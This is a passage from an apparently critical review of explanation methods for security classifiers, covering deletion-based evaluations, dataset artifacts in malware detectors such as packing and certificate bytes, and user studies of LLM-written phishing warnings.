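An example from Warnecke and colleagues shows that judging explanations by their plausibility could easily lead to the wrong conclusion. A short C++ program reserves space for 50 characters, fills a second block of memory with 100, and copies all 100 into the first. The copying call, memmove, causes the overflow. LIME highlighted memmove and counted wmemset, the call that fills the second block, as evidence *against* a vulnerability. Integrated Gradients highlighted wmemset.

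VulDeePecker replaces numbers with placeholders such as INT0 before passing the code to the network, so the network couldn't compare 100 with 50. It therefore can't have found the bug the way a programmer would, even though a programmer would probably prefer LIME's explanation.

### Deleting the top features

To compare explanations with the network itself, Warnecke and colleagues deleted the features that each method ranked highest and measured what happened to the score. They call the result descriptive accuracy:

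DA_k(x, f) = f(x | x₁ = 0, …, x_k = 0)_c,

where x₁ to x_k are the k highest-ranked features of item x, and c is the class that the network originally predicted. If the explanation is right, the score for class c should fall quickly as k grows. The area under the curve of score against k summarises the test in one number, and lower is better.

| System | Integrated Gradients | Relevance propagation | Plain gradients | LIME | LEMNA | SHAP |
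|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 0.446 | 0.474 | 0.472 | 0.580 | 0.656 | 0.891 |
| Mimicus+ | 0.206 | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.257 | 0.405 | 0.565 |
| Damd | 0.499 | 0.504 | 0.858 | 0.919 | 0.983 | 0.966 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.574 | 0.625 | 0.856 | 0.571 | 0.764 | 0.869 |

Integrated Gradients did best on three systems and practically tied with LIME on the fourth. The differences were largest on Damd, where deleting the instructions that LEMNA or SHAP ranked highest left the score almost unchanged.

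LIME beat LEMNA on all four systems, including the PDF classifier, on which Guo and colleagues had found LIME about as bad as random selection. The number of altered copies doesn't explain the reversal, because both teams used 500. But Warnecke and colleagues used a mixture of three regressions for LEMNA instead of six, and they measured the fall in the score, whereas Guo and colleagues counted changed labels. It isn't clear how much either difference contributed.

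Warnecke and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients or relevance propagation to anyone who has the model's weights, and LIME to anyone who doesn't. The recommendation of LIME is less well supported. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025), in *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection*, left LIME out of their comparison because SHAP had been rated above LIME in another evaluation.

Someone without access to a classifier's internals can train a second network on its outputs and explain that network instead. Warnecke and colleagues tried this with relevance propagation. The explanations of the copies shared about 70% of their top ten features with those of the original for Drebin+, and about 55% for Mimicus+. The Drebin+ copies agreed with each other more (about 85%) than with the original, so someone who relied on agreement between copies would overestimate how well their explanations matched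 the original's.

### What deletion with zeros measures

To delete a feature in the deletion test, Warnecke and colleagues set it to 0 for Drebin+ and Mimicus+, replaced it with a no-op instruction for Damd, and replaced it with a vector of zeros for VulDeePecker. The altered inputs may be unlike anything in the network's training data, so a fall in the score could reflect the strangeness of the input as well as the importance of the feature.

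Setting a deleted feature to zero is also a choice of baseline. In the phishing scorer from the previous section, a page on a new domain (A) with a password form (B) scores 0.90. Setting B to 0 lowers the score to 0.10, and setting A to 0 lowers it to 0.15. An explanation that ranks B first therefore does better on the test, and the Shapley values ranked B first when the baseline had neither feature. If "deleting" a feature instead means giving it the value it has on an ordinary bank login page, deleting A still lowers the score to 0.15, but deleting B leaves it at 0.90 because the login page has a password form too. The explanation that ranks A first now does much better, although the page and the scorer are the same.

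Like a baseline of zeros, the test cannot show that a feature's absence affected the score. If a page scores low because it has no password form, an explanation that correctly ranked the missing form first would appear to have failed.

In the PDF results, for example, Warnecke and colleagues list the features that Integrated Gradients most often picked for malicious files, with the share of files that have each one. One of them, a measure of where the pages sit in the file, is nonzero in 100.0% of benign files and 100.0% of malicious ones. With values reduced to zeros and ones, this feature is the same for practically every file and can't help separate the classes. The network can still attach a large weight to it, which acts as a constant push towards "malicious". Integrated Gradients attributes that push to the feature, and deleting the feature removes the push. But the score after deletion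 is for a kind of file that is rare or absent in the dataset.

Warnecke and colleagues give a vector of zeros as an example baseline for Integrated Gradients, which would suit a test that sets features to zero. However, LIME and SHAP also set features to 0 when they make their altered copies, so they share that advantage but still mostly did worse. The gap on Damd (0.499 for Integrated Gradients, 0.919 for LIME) is also very large for the baseline to explain. The case for the weight-based methods is therefore fairly strong, but small differences in the table mean little. Guo and colleagues' augmentation test, which copies feature values from one file into another, would have been a useful check because it doesn't depend on zeros.

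Bhusal and colleagues' results agree, though they used a similar kind of test. They measured how well attributions correlate with falls in the score when features change. Integrated Gradients averaged 0.777, LIME 0.217 and SHAP 0.171. Plain gradients had the lowest correlation, at 0.105, so their conclusion that gradient-based methods consistently outperformed the others isn't quite right.

Their most instructive case is Occlusion, a method that replaces features with baseline values and records how much the output changes. The test does nearly the same thing, so Occlusion's score of 0.676, slightly above DeepLIFT's, is unsurprising. But its ten highest-ranked features for malicious PDFs began with the time zone of the creation date, included the number of US-letter-sized boxes, and left out JavaScript. Bhusal and colleagues consider this a poor explanation and conclude that numerical tests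 alone can mislead.

They may be right, but the list could also accurately describe a classifier that relies on odd features. In Warnecke and colleagues' data, the same time-zone feature is present in 99.9% of malicious PDFs and 85.5% of benign ones, and Integrated Gradients also picked it out. A network trained on these files could well have learned to use it. Rejecting an explanation because an expert finds it odd would hide the kind of fault that a developer wants to find.

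### Long lists and empty lists

The remaining criteria concern whether an analyst could use the output. A *sparse* explanation gives most features a relevance close to zero, leaving only a few to examine. Warnecke and colleagues compared two explanations of a sample of GoldDream, Android malware that intercepts incoming texts and calls and sends the information to an outside server. Relevance propagation gave 14 features a relevance above 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1, while LEMNA gave 2,048 features a relevance above that threshold. LEMNA's constraint on neighbouring weights was supposed to pick out meaningful runs of code, but it spread the relevance over whole stretches of the program. Sparsity alone is worth little, because the few features an explanation marks may be irrelevant.

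A method is *complete* if it can produce a usable explanation for every possible input. SHAP failed this for an app that Drebin+ classified as benign, returning zero for every feature. Warnecke and colleagues attribute the failure to the altered copies of the app that SHAP uses to fit its regression. Few features make an app look malicious and many make it look benign, so switching features off at random rarely changes the classification from benign to malicious. If every copy is classified the same way, the regression has no variation to fit.

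They estimate that a method of this kind needs at least 5% of the copies to switch class. Nearly all malicious apps met that requirement, but far fewer benign apps did. For Drebin+, they report the benign share as 24.2%, 31% and 32.6% in different places, and for Damd it was at most 5.9%. The classifier also labels the malware it misses as benign, so an analyst who asks why it missed a sample may well get an empty list.

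The empty list is arguably less misleading than the explanation plain gradients gave for the same benign app. Gradients highlighted its use of a touchscreen, its launcher entry and its permission to access the internet. Warnecke and colleagues observe that these features are also common in malicious apps and are little help in judging whether an app is harmless. The more natural explanation is that the app has none of the features typical of malware, but a method that only switches features off can't show that.

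### Changing lists

Warnecke and colleagues call a method *stable* if it gives the same explanation when run again on the same item. They ran each method three times and measured the average overlap between the runs' top features.

| System | LIME | LEMNA | SHAP | Each weight-based method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 0.480 | 0.421 | 0.257 | 1.000 |
| Mimicus+ | 0.446 | 0.304 | 0.411 | 1.000 |
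| Damd | 0.040 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 1.000 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.446 | 0.416 | 0.440 | 1.000 |

On average, two LEMNA explanations of the same PDF share three of their top ten features. In one pair of runs that Warnecke and colleagues print, some of the most relevant features in each run received very little relevance in the other. The file and the classifier were the same in both runs, and only the random copies differed. An analyst who ran the tool once would not see this variation.

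The overlap for Damd is close to zero, which is unsurprising because 500 copies are far too few to estimate weights for an app with hundreds of thousands of instructions.

The other three methods got perfect scores because they involve no random sampling. Plain gradients gave the same explanation every time on Damd but still did badly in the deletion test. Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, add that repeatability on one input doesn't imply similar explanations for similar inputs, and that gradient-based methods can produce drastically different explanations for two nearly identical images.

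Their remedy is to add small random noise to the input many times, explain each noisy version, and report the median relevance of each feature with a confidence interval. In their experiments, which are mostly on images, this made explanations considerably steadier and also improved LEMNA on language data. The confidence interval seems the most useful part for security, because an analyst could use it to see when a feature's rank is mostly due to chance. But the approach depends on slightly altered inputs having similar explanations, and a PDF described by zeros and ones can't be altered slightly, because the smallest possible change switches a whole feature on or off.

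It also multiplies the computing time. Warnecke and colleagues call a method *efficient* if it doesn't delay an expert's normal work. On Damd, LEMNA took an average of 690 seconds per app, compared with 0.74 for LIME and 0.013 for relevance propagation. Explaining even ten noisy versions of an average app with LEMNA would therefore take nearly two hours. The largest app, which had 530,000 features, took LEMNA about an hour to explain once. On PDFs, LIME took 28 milliseconds and relevance propagation less than two millionths of a second. An analyst with a single alert wouldn't notice that difference, but a developer explaining every file in a training set would.

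The last criterion is *robustness* to attack. Researchers have shown that an adversary can separate an explanation from the prediction it is supposed to explain. Warnecke and colleagues rated all six methods weak on this criterion.

### Artifacts in the training data

Warnecke and colleagues also read the explanations as an analyst might, and found signs that the classifiers had learned peculiarities of their datasets.

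In the PDF data, JavaScript dominated the explanations of malicious verdicts, which fits the rule of thumb that Guo and colleagues had noticed. It is at least a sensible clue, since it appears in about 88% of malicious files and 6% of benign ones. Other prominent features have no obvious link to malice, including the number of trailer sections (a structural part of every PDF) and the number of US-letter-sized boxes, which later appeared in Bhusal and colleagues' lists too.

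Drebin+'s malicious verdicts rested on features such as the permission to send text messages and a call that reads the SIM card's country. Both fit a common type of Android malware that secretly sends texts to premium-rate numbers. Drebin+'s benign verdicts often rested on the touchscreen, launcher and internet features, which Warnecke and colleagues regard as an artifact.

VulDeePecker gave weight to semicolons, brackets and equals signs. It also cuts every snippet to 50 tokens, which in the buffer overflow example removed most of the line that creates the destination buffer. Warnecke and colleagues suspect that the network partly memorised its training data.

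The paper reports artifacts in all four systems, but its discussion of Damd describes none. The instructions highlighted for Damd matched what the malware does. In the GoldDream family, they came from the routine that intercepts texts and calls, and the same sequence appeared in every sample.

Except for the frequency counts, these findings come from inspection. Warnecke and colleagues judged that US-letter boxes "can hardly be related to security", but they did not report retraining the classifier without the feature. The touchscreen finding is particularly uncertain. If the features occur about as often in both classes, they can't help much in predicting the label, and they may rank high only because the explanation methods attribute a benign verdict to whatever features the app has.

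### Explanations with a guarantee

In later work, Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani compared SHAP with VoTE-XAI, which uses logic instead of sampling, on a classifier that flags attacks in 5G mobile network traffic. The classifier is a large set of decision trees, trained separately on three datasets with 83, 92 and 478 features. The researchers explained 268 correct alerts.

VoTE-XAI starts with all the feature values of an alert and tries to discard them one by one. It drops a feature only if the remaining values still guarantee the verdict, whatever values the discarded features take. The values left at the end form a minimal set that is sufficient for the verdict. Létoffé and colleagues define a feature as relevant if it belongs to such a set, so the experiment tests their criticism of SHAP on a model larger than a toy example.

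SHAP and VoTE-XAI differed considerably. For one type of network scan, a feature derived from the time-to-live field of returning packets appeared in 97% of VoTE-XAI's minimal explanations, and the total number of bytes appeared in 91.6%. SHAP gave both features a score of zero. However, every feature that SHAP ranked highly also appeared in VoTE-XAI's explanations.

So SHAP does give zero to some logically relevant features in realistic security models. It is less clear whether an operator should care. An alert can have hundreds of minimal explanations, and how often a feature appears in them doesn't measure how much it moves the score. A feature might also be needed only to rule out combinations of values that never occur in real traffic. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani point out that several of the features SHAP scored at zero, such as the timing of the connection handshake, are known signs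 of these attacks. This makes VoTE-XAI's explanations more plausible, but doesn't show that they describe the classifier better.

Their other measurements favour VoTE-XAI partly because of the setup. Its explanations had 4 to 6 features on the smallest dataset, compared with 16 to 20 for SHAP, and 27 to 41 on the largest, compared with 59 to 90. But the SHAP counts include every feature with a positive score, however small, and a reader could stop after the first ten.

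They also use "stability" differently from Warnecke and colleagues, to mean that alerts of the same attack type receive similar explanations. SHAP's scores varied widely. In one type of flooding attack, the score for average packet size ranged from 1.05 to 8.28. This may be a fault, or the classifier may really have relied on packet size more in some floods than in others. This version of SHAP calculates scores directly from the decision trees instead of sampling copies, so the variation is not the run-to-run randomness that Warnecke and colleagues found.

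Computing a single minimal explanation took about 2 milliseconds or less, compared with about 30 milliseconds for SHAP. Computing all the minimal explanations for one attack type on the largest dataset took around 17 hours.

The guarantee covers only the model. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani acknowledge that whether the attribution is also valid as security ground truth depends on the classifier's accuracy. They examined all 37 false alarms from one dataset and noticed that the explanations included traffic volume and packet size but lacked the handshake and routing features that accompanied real attacks. They suggest that an expert could use this pattern to give likely false alarms lower priority. The idea is reasonable, but they found the pattern in those 37 alerts and did not test it on new ones.

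## Malware classifiers that learned packing and signatures instead of behaviour

An accurate explanation of a classifier can still mislead its reader about malware, because the classifier may have learned something false. Mohammed and Zhang (2026) studied a likely case in *Beyond the Wrapper*. They trained classifiers on Windows programs, extracted the features that mattered most to each classifier, and examined the files to find out what those features were. Most had little to do with what malware does.

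### Packing and the four groups of files

Packing compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a routine that restores the original when the program runs. A classifier that analyses the file without running it gets mostly scrambled data. Malware authors pack programs to hide their code, but software companies also do it to protect intellectual property and prevent license abuse. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) reports that in three years of files from a security vendor, about 75% of the malicious files were packed, as were up to 50% of the benign ones.

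Packing is weak evidence of malice, but commercial detectors appear to treat it as strong evidence. Aghakhani and colleagues took 613 programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10, packed them with the commercial packer Themida, and submitted them to VirusTotal. Six of VirusTotal's engines rely on machine learning and don't run the file. Of the 613 harmless programs, 553 were flagged by at least five of those six engines.

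Mohammed and Zhang reused a dataset that Aghakhani and colleagues built. It has 33,681 packed malicious files, 12,647 packed benign files and 4,396 unpacked benign files, but no unpacked malware. Each file has 56,526 features, including header fields, imported functions, text strings, and short sequences of bytes or processor instructions.

They used these files to build six training mixes of about 8,792 files each. Half of every mix was packed malware. The benign half was entirely unpacked in the first mix and entirely packed in the sixth. They trained TabNet five times on each mix, with different samples. TabNet is a neural network for tabular data that selects a few features at each step. Every run reached an accuracy above 90%.

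### How TRUSTEE imitates a whole model

To find out what the networks had learned, Mohammed and Zhang used TRUSTEE, which Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) introduced in *AI/ML for Network Security*. Unlike LIME and SHAP, it builds a surrogate for the entire classifier, in the form of a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions about features that ends in a verdict). The procedure is:

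1. Run the classifier on its training data and replace the true labels with the classifier's own verdicts.
2. Draw a random sample, of perhaps 30%, and train a tree on part of it.
3. Try the tree on the rest of the sample. Wherever it disagrees with the classifier, add that item to the data again, so that later trees are more likely to get it right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 50 times and keep the tree with the highest fidelity, meaning the one whose verdicts best match the classifier's.
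5. Prune this tree to the few branches that handle the most items.
6. Repeat everything about ten times and return the tree that agrees most with the others.

Because of step 1, a good tree reproduces the classifier's mistakes as well as its correct verdicts.

Jacobs and colleagues first applied TRUSTEE to published models of network traffic. One was a neural network that distinguished VPN traffic (which travels through an encrypted tunnel) from ordinary traffic almost perfectly. The decision tree that TRUSTEE extracted used only bytes 43, 47 and 49 of each recording, and it reproduced every one of the network's verdicts. The ordinary recordings began with a header that about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked, so byte 49 was usually a protocol number in VPN traffic and part of a hardware address in ordinary traffic, neither of which indicates whether traffic went through a VPN.

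Jacobs and colleagues changed those three bytes in the VPN recordings. If the tree had described the network's full reasoning, the network would have misclassified every recording, but its accuracy did not change. It fell to the level of a coin toss only when they altered the first 128 bytes. The network had apparently learned many header quirks, and the tree needed only three of them to reproduce its verdicts. A tree can therefore have perfect fidelity in TRUSTEE's sense, matching every output of the model, without capturing everything the model relies on.

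Another test used Heartbleed, an attack that makes a server reveal the contents of its memory. The tree identified these attacks by the size of the server's largest reply. When Jacobs and colleagues removed that feature, timing between packets worked almost as well, because the attacker in the training data had never closed the connection. They generated 1,000 new attacks that did close it, and the classifier missed them all. The replies were about as large as before, so the original tree would presumably have caught the new attacks. The tree was useful mainly because it led the researchers to look at the data and design a better test.

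In a 2025 editorial, *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, the same group (Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues) report that none of the nine published networking models they examined was credible. The editorial was not peer reviewed, and because they chose the models through an informal survey, the result doesn't show how common such faults are.

### "QQSV"

In the first run on the first malware mix, the most important feature was the string "QQSV", with an importance of 0.527 on a scale where the scores in a tree add up to 1. It also ranked first in three of the other four runs. The string appeared in 3,018 of the 4,396 unpacked benign files (69%) and in 339 of the 4,396 packed malicious ones (8%).

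Mohammed and Zhang found the string in the part of the file that holds the program's code. Its four letters are the bytes of four processor instructions (push ecx, push ecx, push ebx, push esi) displayed as text. The files that contained the string also had a Rich header, a block of metadata left by Microsoft's compiler tools. The string is therefore a by-product of compilation, and malware built with the same tools could contain it too. Packing scrambles the code and usually destroys the string, so the classifier had in effect learned to check whether ordinary compiled code was visible.

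The agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it appears. Mohammed and Zhang wanted the five samples to overlap as little as possible. But the dataset has only 4,396 unpacked benign files and the first mix uses all of them, so its benign half was identical in every run.

### Adding packed benign files

| Mix | Unpacked benign | Packed benign | Packed malicious | Usual top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
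| 1 | 4,396 | 0 | 4,396 | "QQSV" |
| 2 | 3,517 | 879 | 4,396 | Certificate bytes |
| 3 | 2,637 | 1,758 | 4,396 | Certificate bytes |
| 4 | 1,758 | 2,637 | 4,396 | Certificate bytes |
| 5 | 879 | 3,517 | 4,396 | Certificate bytes |
| 6 | 0 | 4,396 | 4,396 | Certificate bytes |

Once a fifth of the benign files were packed, fragments of digital certificates replaced "QQSV", which had usually ranked first. Software companies sign their programs with these certificates so that Windows can check who published them. In the third mix, one six-byte fragment appeared in 67% of the packed benign files and 61% of the unpacked ones, but in only 4% of the packed malware. This feature separates benign from malicious files in the dataset, whether or not they are packed.

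Mohammed and Zhang count the certificate bytes as an artifact because they don't describe behaviour. That is more debatable than it is for "QQSV", because a signature is some evidence about a file if legitimate companies sign their software more often than malware authors do. But the classifier detects bytes that look like part of a certificate without checking that the signature is valid, so an attacker could copy those bytes into a malicious file.

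Aghakhani and colleagues had already shown that a similar attack works. They took malware that their own classifier detected and inserted byte sequences common in benign files. The modified malware behaved the same but escaped detection.

*Beyond the Wrapper* puts the share of important features unrelated to malicious behaviour at "over 85-90%", but this figure depends on which features count as behavioural. Mohammed and Zhang treat instruction sequences as behavioural because they come from executable code, yet they treat "QQSV", which is also an instruction sequence, as an artifact. For the fifth mix they list the top three features of each run, and seven of those 15 are instruction sequences, though with fairly low importance.

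The classifiers' failure to learn behaviour is partly a problem with their inputs. If a program is fully encrypted, nothing in the file shows what it does until it runs. When Aghakhani and colleagues encrypted entire programs with their own packer, a classifier trained on the results could not tell benign programs from malicious ones at all.

### Did the trees match the classifiers?

Mohammed and Zhang report no fidelity scores for their trees, so we don't know how well the trees imitated the networks. They set TRUSTEE to draw 10% of the data for each tree, which left about 880 files for choosing among 56,526 features. With so few files, several features will often separate the classes equally well, and which one appears in the tree can be a matter of chance. In the five runs on the third mix, four different certificate fragments appeared at the top of the trees. The problem isn't peculiar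 to TRUSTEE, since Li and Gadyatskaya report that several established methods for explaining whole malware models scored zero on stability. The consistent use of certificates is therefore more informative than the particular fragment used.

They also didn't test the explanation by altering the files, as Jacobs and colleagues had done with the VPN traffic. They could have added "QQSV" to packed malware, or removed the certificates from benign programs, and checked whether the verdicts changed.

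On EMBER, an earlier version of the EMBER2024 benchmark, Mohammed and Zhang explained XGBoost, a classifier that combines hundreds of small decision trees. In two of three runs, a single feature received an importance of 1.0. In one of those runs, the feature was whether the program imports GetDC, a Windows function used for drawing on the screen. They conclude that the classifier depends almost entirely on one feature, but a poor surrogate seems the likelier explanation. The classifier's accuracy was above 95%, and it is hard to believe that checking for one drawing function could reproduce its verdicts.

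They also ran XGBoost on the six original mixes to check that the findings weren't specific to TabNet. For the first mix, the five features and their importance scores match TabNet's to the third decimal place, which is almost certainly a copying error. The scores for the other mixes differ from TabNet's, and certificates rank first in most of them, so these results support the claim that different models learn the same shortcut.

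### Two readings of the same tree

Suppose the tree for the first mix is accurate and the network does rely on "QQSV". A developer who sees "QQSV" at the top of the tree can infer that the training data is flawed, find that every benign file in it is unpacked, and add packed ones.

Someone who takes the tree as information about malware would conclude that harmless programs contain "QQSV" and malicious ones don't. This is a reasonable rule in the training mix, where 4,057 of the files without the string are malicious and 1,378 are benign, so its absence raises the probability of malware from 50% to 75%. But if packing removes the string from benign programs as often as from malicious ones, its absence from a packed file is no evidence of malware. If a customer received a warning about a legitimate packed installer, with "QQSV is missing" as the reason, the explanation would correctly describe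 why the classifier flagged the file, even though the file is harmless.

Willinger and colleagues suggest that experts could sometimes learn from such trees. An expert might investigate a suspicious rule and discover that it is a valid strategy nobody had noticed. This is possible, but it depends on the investigation, because a tree that contained a real discovery about malware could look exactly like the one with "QQSV", with the same importance score.

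### What the researchers had to know

TRUSTEE supplied a string and a number. To recognise the string as an artifact, Mohammed and Zhang needed to know how processor instructions look as bytes, what compilers leave in a program and how packing changes it. For the later mixes they also needed to recognise pieces of certificates, and they worked with cybersecurity experts to interpret the features. One fragment ends in "US", which a specialist would recognise as a certificate's country field but other readers might mistake for part of a word.

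They also needed to know which files were packed. Aghakhani and colleagues had determined this using a sandbox (an isolated environment for running suspicious programs) and several detection tools.

Someone without this knowledge could not have identified the fault from the first mix. All its benign files are unpacked and all its malicious files are packed, so the counts cannot show whether "QQSV" is a sign of harmless software or of unpacked software. Unpacked malware would distinguish the two, but the dataset has none. A non-specialist could have added packed benign files and seen the string drop out of first place, but only after suspecting that packing was the problem.

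The claim that explanations expose such faults is therefore only partly right. Aghakhani and colleagues found the packing bias without TRUSTEE. They trained a classifier on unpacked benign and packed malicious files, tested it on packed benign ones, and got a high rate of false alarms. TRUSTEE's trees contributed more in the later mixes, where they pointed to certificates, a shortcut that the accuracy figures did not reveal.

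Other methods also need an expert to decide what counts as a fault. In *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) applied Integrated Gradients to two networks that read a program's raw bytes. They chose in advance three regions of the file that they considered irrelevant, including the unused gaps that compilers leave between sections. On 210 benign programs, these gaps received 26% of the attribution in one network and 41% in the other, measured by squared size. On 210 malicious programs, the shares were 9% and 11%.

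These figures suggest that both networks use the gaps as a sign of harmless software. However, the samples are small, and malware authors can also put material in the gaps. The method can only measure shortcuts that someone has thought of, and Perasso and colleagues consider it very likely that the networks have learned others.

Fixing one shortcut can also reveal another. *In Search of netUnicorn* (Beltiukov, Guo and colleagues, 2023) used TRUSTEE to find a shortcut in network-traffic models, then collected new data to remove it. The retrained models relied on a different shortcut, so the researchers refined their data collection again. The models then appeared free of shortcuts, but the researchers could not rule out other biases.

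## Phishing warnings with explanations, read by ordinary users

Mohammed and Zhang needed cybersecurity experts to recognise fragments of a certificate. Someone who receives a phishing warning has to judge the explanation without such help, and often makes the final decision about the email. In *APOLLO*, Desolda, Greco and Viganò (2024) describe the usual arrangement, in which a mail system filters out known threats, then attaches a warning to emails in a grey zone, for instance those that a classifier rates as 60% to 95% likely to be phishing. If those ratings are accurate, between 5% and 40% of the emails in the zone are genuine, so a good explanation has to help people when the warning is wrong as well as when it is right.

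### How APOLLO writes a warning

APOLLO is a tool that uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to classify an email and write the warning. It works in four steps:

1. A script strips the formatting from the email and separates the headers, subject, body and web addresses.
2. It looks up the first web address only. VirusTotal returns the number of scanners that rate the address harmless, malicious or "undetected", and another service returns the country of the server.
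3. GPT-4o receives all of this and returns a label, a probability of phishing, a list of persuasion techniques, and three to five features that point to danger or legitimacy.
4. A second prompt asks GPT-4o to pick the most relevant feature and write at most 50 words for readers who know nothing about security. The message has to describe the feature, the hazard and the consequences of a successful attack.

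In step 3, the language model writes the label before the reasons, so the written reasons can't have contributed to the label. Desolda and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations may not reflect the model's internal processes. The second prompt also includes no instruction to express doubt, so an email rated 60% likely to be phishing can get as firm a warning as one rated 99%.

Desolda and colleagues tested the classifier on 4,000 emails, half of them phishing. GPT-4o classified 97.4% correctly without scan results and 99.9% with them, but the scans were simulated. The emails were old and VirusTotal now recognises nearly all the addresses in them, so the researchers made up vote counts to represent different stages of an attack. In the runs that reached 99.9%, every phishing email had at least six "malicious" votes and every genuine email had none, which practically gave the model the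 answer.

When Desolda and colleagues reversed the votes, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to about 45%. The published figures imply that it then flagged virtually every genuine email as phishing. They call the model robust because it still caught about 90% of the phishing emails, but a model that flags nearly every email would also catch most phishing.

### Twenty people and four warnings

The user study had 20 paid participants, recruited through the website Prolific. They saw screenshots of four emails that the researchers described as flagged. For each email, they imagined clicking the link and getting the warning shown below it.

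One of the emails, from Facebook, was genuine. APOLLO, which then ran on GPT-4 Turbo, had correctly classified it as genuine, so the researchers forced it to write a warning. They also chose the feature that each of the four warnings would explain, and told the model that the email was suspicious because of that feature. The participants therefore rated reasons that the researchers had chosen and GPT had put into words.

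| Reason given in the warning | Email | Understood (of 5) | Trusted (of 5) | Would not continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The link is a string of numbers | Phishing | 4.9 | 4.25 | 76.2% |
| ".com" is in an odd place in the address | Phishing | 4.75 | 4.05 | 76.2% |
| The link text and destination differ | Genuine | 4.75 | 3.8 | 61.9% |
| The site's domain is very new | Phishing | 4.9 | 4.25 | 76.2% |

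Desolda and colleagues compared these ratings with those from an earlier study, in which other participants had rated four warnings. Three were the warnings of Chrome, Firefox and Edge, which contain no explanation, and the fourth had an explanation written by experts. APOLLO's four warnings scored significantly higher on understanding in all 16 comparisons, with small effects against the browsers' warnings and medium to large effects against the experts' warning. Eight comparisons favoured APOLLO on interest, and four did on trust. For the experts' warning, 52.8% of participants said they would not continue to the website.

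The advantage in understanding is fairly convincing, but it is self-reported. When asked which words were confusing or too technical, participants named "domain" seven times and "top-level" five times. High ratings are also common in this field. In *PiMRef* (2025), another email detector with explanations, volunteers with computer science backgrounds rated the explanations 4.7 out of 5 for helpfulness.

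Nobody in the APOLLO study clicked on a link, so the results on stopping reflect only what participants said they intended to do. None of the questions were about whether the warning was correct.

### Does a weak explanation expose a false alarm?

Desolda and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the explanations helped people recognise the false alarm, because the warning on the Facebook email had the lowest trust score and fewer people said they would stop. They suggest that trying to explain a false alarm might itself alert the user to the mistake.

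The evidence for this is very weak. There were no significant differences among the four warnings. The percentages fit 21 respondents better than the reported 20, and if there were 21, the gap between 76.2% and 61.9% is three people. A trust score of 3.8 is also closer to "confident" than to "neutral", and most participants would still have avoided a genuine email. The four emails also differed in other ways, so people may simply have found the Facebook one more familiar.

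The explanation wasn't obviously weak either. It falsely described the link as pointing to "a different, suspicious website", and nobody can check a link in a screenshot. Desolda and colleagues call the message erroneous yet credible, so readers seem unlikely to have noticed the error from the message alone.

Cau, Desolda and colleagues (2025) ran a much better test of the idea in *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?*. Their 750 participants believed they were trying out a new email program. The inbox held 14 emails, two of them phishing. Anyone who clicked a phishing link got a warning, and the program also showed one for a link in a genuine email. The researchers then recorded how often people continued to the website.

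There were five groups of 150 people. One group's warnings had explanations written by experts, using data from an earlier experiment. For the other four, a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.3 70B) wrote either feature-based explanations, which point to something suspicious in the email, or counterfactual ones, which describe a change that would have made the system accept it.

| Language-model explanations | Continued after a correct warning | Continued after the false alarm |
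|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | 11.03% | 14.06% |
| Counterfactual | 12.04% | 10.00% |

People obeyed the false alarm 86% to 90% of the time (about 90% with the experts' explanations) and the correct warnings 88% to 89% of the time, so there is little sign that they could tell the wrong warning from the right ones. The two styles did not differ significantly on either kind of email.

The paper's abstract says that counterfactual explanations reduced false-positive rates. This claim appears to be based on fewer people continuing after the false alarm. But by the paper's own criterion, a higher rate of continuing is better in that case because it means that people recognised the mistake, so the counterfactual explanations did slightly worse.

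Participants who found Claude's warnings easier to understand were less likely to continue past the false alarm, and so were those who put more trust in Llama's feature-based warnings. Cau and colleagues ran many regressions, so either result could be due to chance. Still, understanding and trust, the main successes of the APOLLO study, were both associated here with obeying a wrong warning.

Claude's feature-based explanations came closest to getting people to heed correct warnings and dismiss false ones. With them, about 7.5% of people continued after a correct warning (the paper also gives 8.9%). The pooled figures imply that about 14% continued after the false alarm, so about six in seven still obeyed it.

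Obeying the warnings may have been sensible, since ignoring one could be harmful and skipping a link in a made-up inbox had no downside. The researchers had also checked the explanations by hand and discarded any with invented content, so an automatic system without this check could do worse.

While choosing the models, the researchers found that two, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B, could not be made to give a reason for flagging the genuine email, and excluded both. In a real warning system, such a refusal might be a better sign of a false alarm than a weak explanation.

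### Evidence that explanations help

Cau and colleagues had no group without explanations because an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers had already compared warnings with and without them. In that experiment, 20.8% of people continued to the site after a generic phishing warning, compared with 11.8% after a warning with an explanation (p = 0.032). But persuading more people to stop is only an improvement when the warning is correct, and this comparison doesn't show how explanations affect people's judgement of false alarms.

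Explanations also helped in Wang, Zhai and colleagues' *Can You Walk Me Through It?* (2025), which tested a detector for phishing text messages. The detector follows redirects, takes screenshots of the linked page, and looks up the domain and the brand. A language model then writes a short explanation. In user studies with 175 people, the explanations significantly improved detection across age groups. The result is encouraging because the explanations draw on evidence from outside the message. Wang and colleagues still list AI errors and disagreements between people and the AI as open problems.

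Trusting a good detector can be reasonable even without an explanation. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a paper on simulated phishing campaigns, summarises a 2021 laboratory experiment with 865 participants by Chen, Zahedi and colleagues. When the detector was more accurate, people's trust matched its performance better, and those who relied on it more were better at avoiding phishing websites.

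In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 34 non-experts each judged three emails alone and three with a chat assistant, based on Llama 2 7B, that they could question. Their F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms, was 0.81 alone and 0.84 with the assistant. The assistant scored 0.75 by itself. It caught every phishing email, but its precision of 0.60 implies that it would have flagged two of the three genuine ones.

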